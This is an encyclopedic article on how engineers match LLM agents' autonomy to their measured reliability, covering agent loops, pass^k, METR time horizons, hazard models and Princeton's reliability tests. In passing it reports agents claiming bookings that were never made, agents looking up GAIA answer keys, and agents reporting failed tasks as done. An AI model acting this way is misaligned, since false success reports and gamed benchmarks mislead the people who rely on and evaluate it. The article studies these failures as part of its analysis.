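# Engineering design of autonomous LLM agents relative to their demonstrated reliability

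## What an LLM agent is, and what reliability means for one

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. Besides replying with text as a chatbot does, an agent can search a database, edit files, send an email or charge a credit card. After each action, the model uses the result to choose the next one. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and do research on the web. The engineers who build agents must choose how many decisions to leave to the model, and that choice should depend on how reliably the model makes them.

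For years, nearly everyone in the field used the word "agent" without agreeing on what it meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Other meanings survive, especially outside engineering, where "agent" often means a hoped-for replacement for an employee. Willison's definition has the advantage of describing a mechanism that anyone can inspect.

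### The loop

In this loop, the model only takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold (many engineers say "harness") does everything else. It is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, one long text that contains the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times.

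The growing prompt serves as the agent's short-term memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a set of tools, a written policy and a second language model playing the customer. Suppose the customer wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The agent first asks for a user ID and a reservation number, which the policy requires. Once these are in the prompt, the model requests a tool named `get_reservation_details`, and the scaffold returns the booking. The model then calls `search_direct_flight` and gets Saturday's flights. It describes the proposed change and asks the customer to confirm, because the policy requires a yes before any change to the database.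 After the customer says yes, the model requests `update_reservation_flights`, the scaffold makes the change, and a closing message ends the loop. If the model had kept going without finishing the task, a stopping rule would have ended the loop after 30 actions.

The airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight, but the update tool does not check the fare, so if the model fails to apply the rule, the change still goes through. The agent's closing message is also weak evidence of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, describes an agent that reports booking a flight when the database holds no reservation. Yao and colleagues therefore graded agents on the final state of the database and on any facts the customer had asked for. They concede that this is lenient, since an agent could pass without getting the customer's confirmation.

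Any such test measures a model and a scaffold together. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on the airline tasks with and without the airline's policy in its instructions. Its success rate was about 33% with the policy and 11% without it.

### Workflows and degrees of autonomy

An engineer could offer the same service without letting a model choose the sequence of steps. Ordinary code would ask for the reservation number, look up the fare and refuse any change to a basic economy flight. It would call a language model only to work out which day the customer wants and to phrase the reply. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) calls this kind of design a workflow, in which code written in advance fixes the path and the models work within it. In an agent, by contrast, the model directs its own process and use of tools.

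The workflow just described cannot break the basic economy rule because the code enforces it, but it also cannot help a passenger whose problem its designer did not foresee. Anthropic recommends using the simplest arrangement that works, often a single call to a model, and recommends agents only for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

Many systems sit somewhere between the two. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does before a person or a fixed rule can intervene, and engineers were grading it long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. For LLM agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of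 Autonomy for AI Agents* by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. In the flight example, an operator would be an airline clerk who does the rebooking and occasionally asks the agent for a suggestion. An approver would be a customer who only has to say yes to the final change, and an observer would find the change in a log.

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from what the model can do. A strong model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a small, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day has a good deal of autonomy, even if it has very little power because its only tool is a calculator.

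Sometimes the choice is a default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several subscription plans would start in a mode where a classifier screens the agent's tool calls. By February, Claude Code was already working alone for longer stretches, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

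### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, while its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves and how limited the harm is when it fails. Two measures with confusingly similar names quantify part of this difference.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) applied it to programming problems, where automatic tests can identify a working program among many failures. On one of the paper's sample problems, the model had a 0.5% chance of passing in a single attempt, which implies a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That makes the model useful to someone who needs only one working program and can easily test them all.

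It is the wrong measure for an airline's service desk, where nobody can rebook a passenger five times and keep the best result. For such work Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) of 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. Its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) is 0.8^5, or 33%. If its maker reports only pass@5, the agent looks almost perfect, even though it fails at least once in about two out of three sets of five attempts.

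Testers do not know p, so they run each task n times and count the c successes. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

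The 33% above assumes that the agent has the same 80% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and never on the fifth also averages 80%, but its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%. An average of 80% is therefore compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%. On the retail tasks in τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was roughly 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have succeeded nearly every time on some of the tasks.

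Most papers report a single run of each task, which cannot reveal any of this and leaves even the average uncertain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen.

Repeatability is also only part of what people mean when they call a colleague reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts, which by their measurements improved unevenly over two years of fast-rising capability:

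- Consistency means that the agent gets the same result under the same conditions, and does not approve a refund on three tries and deny the identical request on two others.
- Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions shift a little, for instance when a customer writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" or the flight database changes its date format.
- Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a usable guide to which of its results are right.
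- Bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues file under "safety", means that failures stay small and repairable, closer to a misnamed folder than to a permanently deleted one.

Engineering already defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition does not yet apply to agents. An agent can reach the right result by forbidden means, so it is unclear what counts as failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests it will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. Their four parts of reliability are a temporary substitute that testers can compute now.

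An agent that never fails is trivially consistent, so the distinction between capability and reliability doesn't matter at 100% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues grant this but think it has little bearing on anything below 100%. Two agents with the same score can fail very differently, one on a known set of tasks and the other on any task. In a companion essay, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% would be close enough to perfect for unattended, high-stakes work. That range is far above 80%, but it is their judgment and not a measured threshold.

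### When the output takes effect

If an agent gets 90 out of 100 flight changes right and a clerk reviews each draft before submitting it, the clerk spends some time dealing with the ten bad drafts. If the agent submits the changes itself, the same error rate leaves ten passengers with the wrong ticket. Rabanser and colleagues use the same 90% figure to argue that an agent can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. They also argue that coding assistants that are far from fully reliable have been widely adopted because people review their work.

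Review only helps with errors that the reviewer can see. In one of the retail tests by Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer wanted to exchange two items and approved an exchange of the first, unaware that the store allowed only one exchange per order. The agent had this rule in its instructions but made the exchange anyway, so the second item could no longer be exchanged.

An agent can sometimes run unattended without a better success rate. Suppose the ten failures all involve bookings for several passengers. A few lines of code can then send those bookings to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. But if the failures are random and the agent's stated confidence doesn't help predict them, someone has to check all hundred bookings. The pattern of failures can therefore matter more to the system's designer than the 90% success rate.

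A capable model can run at any of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, so a developer cannot choose a level from capability alone. The developer has to judge how much the system should decide alone for each kind of action, based on what tests have shown it does and how often.

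## How errors add up over a long task

The usual shortcut for estimating how often an agent will finish a long task is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If the agent completes each of n steps with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the result, its chance of finishing is p^n. At 95% per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time.

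The formula applies only when every step is essential. An agent that processes 20 unrelated invoices with 95% accuracy gets 19 of them right on average, and an error on one doesn't affect the others.

It also leaves out recovery. An agent in a loop sees the result of each action, so it can often tell that a command failed and try again. Suppose it notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. A step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the agent finishes the 20-step task about 79% of the time. Over 100 steps it finishes about 30% of the time, so errors still add up, but more slowly.

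The 79% is optimistic because it assumes the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that has misread an airline's fare rules will probably misread them again. If retries work only half the time, the success rate per step is 97% and the success rate over 20 steps drops to 54%.

The per-step success rate p also varies from task to task. Suppose an agent has a 99% success rate per step on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent finishes 82% of the first half and 15% of the second. That is 48% overall, where the formula gives 36%. Because the same average per-step accuracy can produce very different results on whole tasks, it is safer to measure whole tasks directly.

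### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete because, as its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

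The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.) The agent then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

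success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are h to t. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours then has four-to-one odds of success, or an 80% chance, on a one-hour task.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. Combining short tasks does not make a longer one, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

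METR's estimates have risen fast, with wide margins of error. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. On the new suite, the horizons of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours at 50%, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the interval is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the suite.

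On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its results. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, which has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so an agent that passes nearly all the tasks could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200.

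On November 20, 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

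The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

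Even an accurate horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, precisely specified and scored by a program. METR calls these tasks much cleaner than most paid work, and compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project. METR (2026) adds that most months-long human work requires collaboration, which the suite does not test.

The gap may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times the figure OpenAI published about its own internal work and 41 times Google's equivalent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Naam derived METR-style horizons for these models from a different capability index, and critics objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, these objections would have to explain a very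 large difference.

### Tasks that always fail

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

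Repeated runs of the same task agree much more often than chance alone would produce. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks. In METR's tests, the runs all agreed on about two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and all 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were.

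These results show that much of what makes a task hard for an agent is unrelated to how long the task takes a person. They don't show that one run influences the next. A calculation that gives an agent one fixed failure rate per step, or per minute, misses these other sources of difficulty. It also overrates retries. Starting again from scratch can work on the third of tasks where GPT-5 had mixed results, but will fail again on the third where it always failed.

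### Half-lives and falling hazard

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length without proposing a reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested one, borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant, as it does for a radioactive atom. The 50% horizon, T50, is then a half-life:

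success rate = 0.5^(t/T50)

This is the p^n formula with minutes of human work in place of steps, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. Doubling a task's length squares its success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model fits one number for each agent, which determines the agent's horizon at every success rate. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, but Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. The constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has two adjustable numbers. Ord took this as indirect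 evidence that long tasks consist of many essential subtasks and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, fewer than 1% would have succeeded on 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for agents as well. The evidence came from Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity:

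success rate = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, while the value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had improved because their hazard rate was lower throughout the task, not because it fell faster.

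A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents did not become more reliable as they worked, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. In the earlier example, half of the tasks had a 1% chance of failure at every step and half had a 9% chance, so the average chance of failure at the first step is 5%. Most of the runs that survive 20 steps are on easy tasks, so the average chance of failure at the next step is about 2.3%, although no single task has become safer. GPT-5 always passed a third of tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that much of the falling hazard could come from such a mixture.

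The value of k matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the limit of what METR's suite could measure in May 2026, the two models give these horizons:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
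| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

On tasks longer than 16 hours, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often than one with a constant hazard. With k = 0.6, it would complete about 20% of 64-hour tasks rather than about 6%. But it fails more often on short tasks, which a cautious designer would want to hand over first.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Both 99% figures in the table are extrapolated from curves that researchers fitted mostly to tasks with far lower success rates. Curves that agree closely in the middle can differ widely at the ends. Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord leans toward the Weibull because it seems more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

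More data of the present kind would not help much in measuring 99% horizons. An agent with a true success rate of 99% fails about three tasks in 300, and one with a rate of 98% fails about six, so telling them apart would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length. METR's suite has 66 of its shortest kind. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

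METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and METR finds it harder to design short tasks and to time people on them. Broken tasks and choices of method would also affect the results much more.

A METR research note from March 2026 shows how much a few failures on easy tasks can change an agent's estimated time horizon. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the logistic curve METR fits to their results. Counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. METR's formula implies that its 99% horizon would increase more than tenfold, from roughly 20 seconds to roughly four minutes.

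Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the human time barely predicts how hard a task is for a model. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Even if an agent's 99% horizon really were 14 minutes, an engineer couldn't treat that as a safe limit, because some 5-minute tasks would be harder for the agent than some 20-minute ones.

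METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown almost in parallel. This doesn't establish how far behind the 99% horizon is. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, it will reach today's 50% horizon in a little over two years under constant hazard, and in more than three and a half years with k = 0.6.

### Comparing agents with people

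Perhaps 99% is the wrong standard, because people often fall short of it. METR's March note cites research that found people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. METR's own testers failed about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so GPT-5's horizon of over two hours was already longer than theirs. On this argument, a fixed threshold such as 80% or 99% has no special meaning, and an employer should ask whether the agent fails more often than the person who would otherwise do the job.

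The right standard for reliability depends on the length of the task. Ord notes that because people have a lower k than agents, an agent would do better than a person with the same 50% horizon on very short tasks and worse on very long ones. An agent can therefore be the more reliable choice for a ten-minute job but the less reliable one for a week's work.

METR's human data are a poor basis for the comparison, though. The contractors did not know the project and were told to be quick, so an experienced employee would probably fail less often. They also differed in ability, and Ord warns that pooling stronger and weaker people could make success fall more slowly with task length even if no individual's hazard rate declined. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

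Even when an agent fails no more often than a contractor, its failures can do more harm, because it may report a failed task as done, whereas a contractor who gives up leaves the task plainly unfinished.

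## What repeated testing shows about agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built tests for their four parts of reliability and presented the final results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, the models became much more accurate, but their reliability on these tests rose only a little.

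### The tests

The group used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated service desk. The group kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists the kinds of error, such as answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Such errors also distort measures of confidence, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

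The group ran each task five times under identical conditions, then ran the tasks again under changed conditions. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In another, each tool call had a 20% chance of hitting a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a "too many requests" error. In a third, the agent got the same information in a different format, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the group asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

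### How the scores work

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then for each task

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, so one failure in five costs almost two thirds of the score. At p = 0.5 the score is (1 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its results are just as repeatable.

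An earlier version of the formula mistakenly reduced a task's score to zero if even one run differed from the others. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its scores, credits four readers with spotting the error. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore too low to compare with the ones below.

The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how much its costs vary. Similar actions make an agent easier to audit, but taking a different route to the same result isn't always a fault. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving action similarity out of the score where flexibility is useful.

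The group measures robustness as the ratio of an agent's accuracy under changed conditions to its normal accuracy, capped at 1. For example, an agent with 80% accuracy normally and 60% with reworded instructions has a robustness to rewording of 60/80, or 0.75.

For predictability, the group measured calibration and discrimination separately. An agent that is 90% confident but right only 55% of the time is badly calibrated. One that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives no hint of which results are wrong. Discrimination captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The Brier score combines the two:

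predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Finally,

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the agent's chance of breaking a rule and the average severity of its violations. They keep this score out of the overall average because the worst failures are rare, and an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so better consistency or calibration can't offset any decline in it.

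### Results

The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. The group has not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

Across the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the airline figures come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

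| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline tasks** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
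| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency barely changed and discrimination fell slightly. Progress was steadier on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily at a service desk with a fixed set of tools than on the open web, though they note that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test protocol could also explain the difference.

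Resource use was also less predictable on GAIA than on the airline tasks. When GPT-5.5 repeated a task, the standard deviation of its resource use was about a sixth of the average on airline tasks and about half on GAIA. Agents in general tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order.

Calibration improved more clearly than anything else. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence on the airline tasks was off by 67 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Most agents were still overconfident on these tasks. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

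Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. Even on the airline tasks, accepting only an agent's most confident results worked no better for most models than picking results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even a well-calibrated agent may therefore not help a clerk choose which bookings to check.

This finding applies only to self-assessment. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because people who use commercial models through ordinary interfaces can't see the models' internal signals. A separate model that reviews the whole run, or a predictor trained on past failures, might detect more errors.

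Robustness to rewording on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 agents. On the airline tasks, rewording only slightly reduced the performance of most leading models. A misread request does less damage when only a few tool calls are possible, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to search for something else entirely.

Some of these losses may come from faulty rewordings rather than from the agents. The group removed very short rewordings but describes no check that the others kept the original meaning. One of its examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings could instead have left out information the agent needed.

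Agents seemed to cope better with technical faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95, with GPT-5.2 the exception at 0.62. But the test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would then end in an error that the agent has to deal with, so high scores are weak evidence that an agent could handle a real outage.

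**Safety.** Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly less severe than Haiku's, averaging 0.6 against 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. These scores depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the group used to assess the logs of much stronger models.

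### Why a weak model can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run.

A simpler explanation for the weakest models' consistency is that they fail the same tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.84, well above GPT-5.5's 0.60, but it answered only 13% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, the consistency score can't fall below 0.55, however the successes are spread over the tasks, while at GPT-5.5's accuracy it can fall to 0.07. The airline tasks allow a fairer comparison because the two models' accuracies, 20.5% and 79.5%, are equally far from 50%, so the lowest possible score is the same for both. GPT-5.5 was slightly more consistent on those tasks, at 0.83 against 0.76.

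This doesn't fully explain the finding, which also covers small models that succeed fairly often. But anyone who picks a small model for its consistency should check that it also succeeds reliably.

### Do the results support the conclusion?

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, as the Haiku example shows, and the Brier score depends on it even more, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would have a predictability score of 0.35 with Haiku's accuracy on the airline tasks and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's, although its confidence would be no better at indicating which tasks it would fail. The two models' actual scores were 0.38 and 0.84. Predictability accounts for more than four fifths of the difference in their overall reliability on the airline tasks, so much of that difference could be higher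 accuracy counted a second time.

The scale of the overall score, by contrast, makes progress look slower. A model that fails five tasks out of six already scores 0.69, because consistent failure raises the score and most agents score near 1 on robustness. That leaves at most 0.31 to gain, and the best agent on the tracker has gained 0.18. The slope of the overall score is therefore hard to interpret, and the results for individual measures are better evidence. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency and discrimination on GAIA are the clearest cases of reliability lagging behind accuracy.

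The airline results also come from only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's published accuracy of 79.5% fits 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), and no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) would give that figure. The other two models' scores in the table also fit three runs per task. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had the same result every time on 21 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. A difference of one task between models could easily be chance. GAIA's 165 questions give firmer results, but the group calls the two benchmarks a narrow slice of the work that agents do.

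The group also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and did not test the models inside products such as Claude Code or Codex. When it audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that every task with an Excel file had failed because a software component was missing. It also found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some had looked up the answers on websites that host copies of GAIA. These problems would have affected scores for reasons largely unrelated to the models' reliability, and the group fixed them for the final version.

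The group set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero wherever it could. At zero, a model should always pick the most likely word, but results still varied, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the models. Many real systems use a higher temperature, so the group warns that its figures may overestimate those systems' reliability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no temperature setting, so the group ran them on their defaults.

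Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy would make separate measures of reliability redundant only if an agent never failed. They expect agents to stay well short of that because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They add that an agent can score highly on a benchmark and still do much worse when its input changes slightly. But they understate how much outcome consistency depends on accuracy, because at 95% accuracy the consistency score can't fall below 0.81. Accuracy constrains the other measures less, since the remaining 5% of failures could still be impossible to spot in advance, or include a deleted database.

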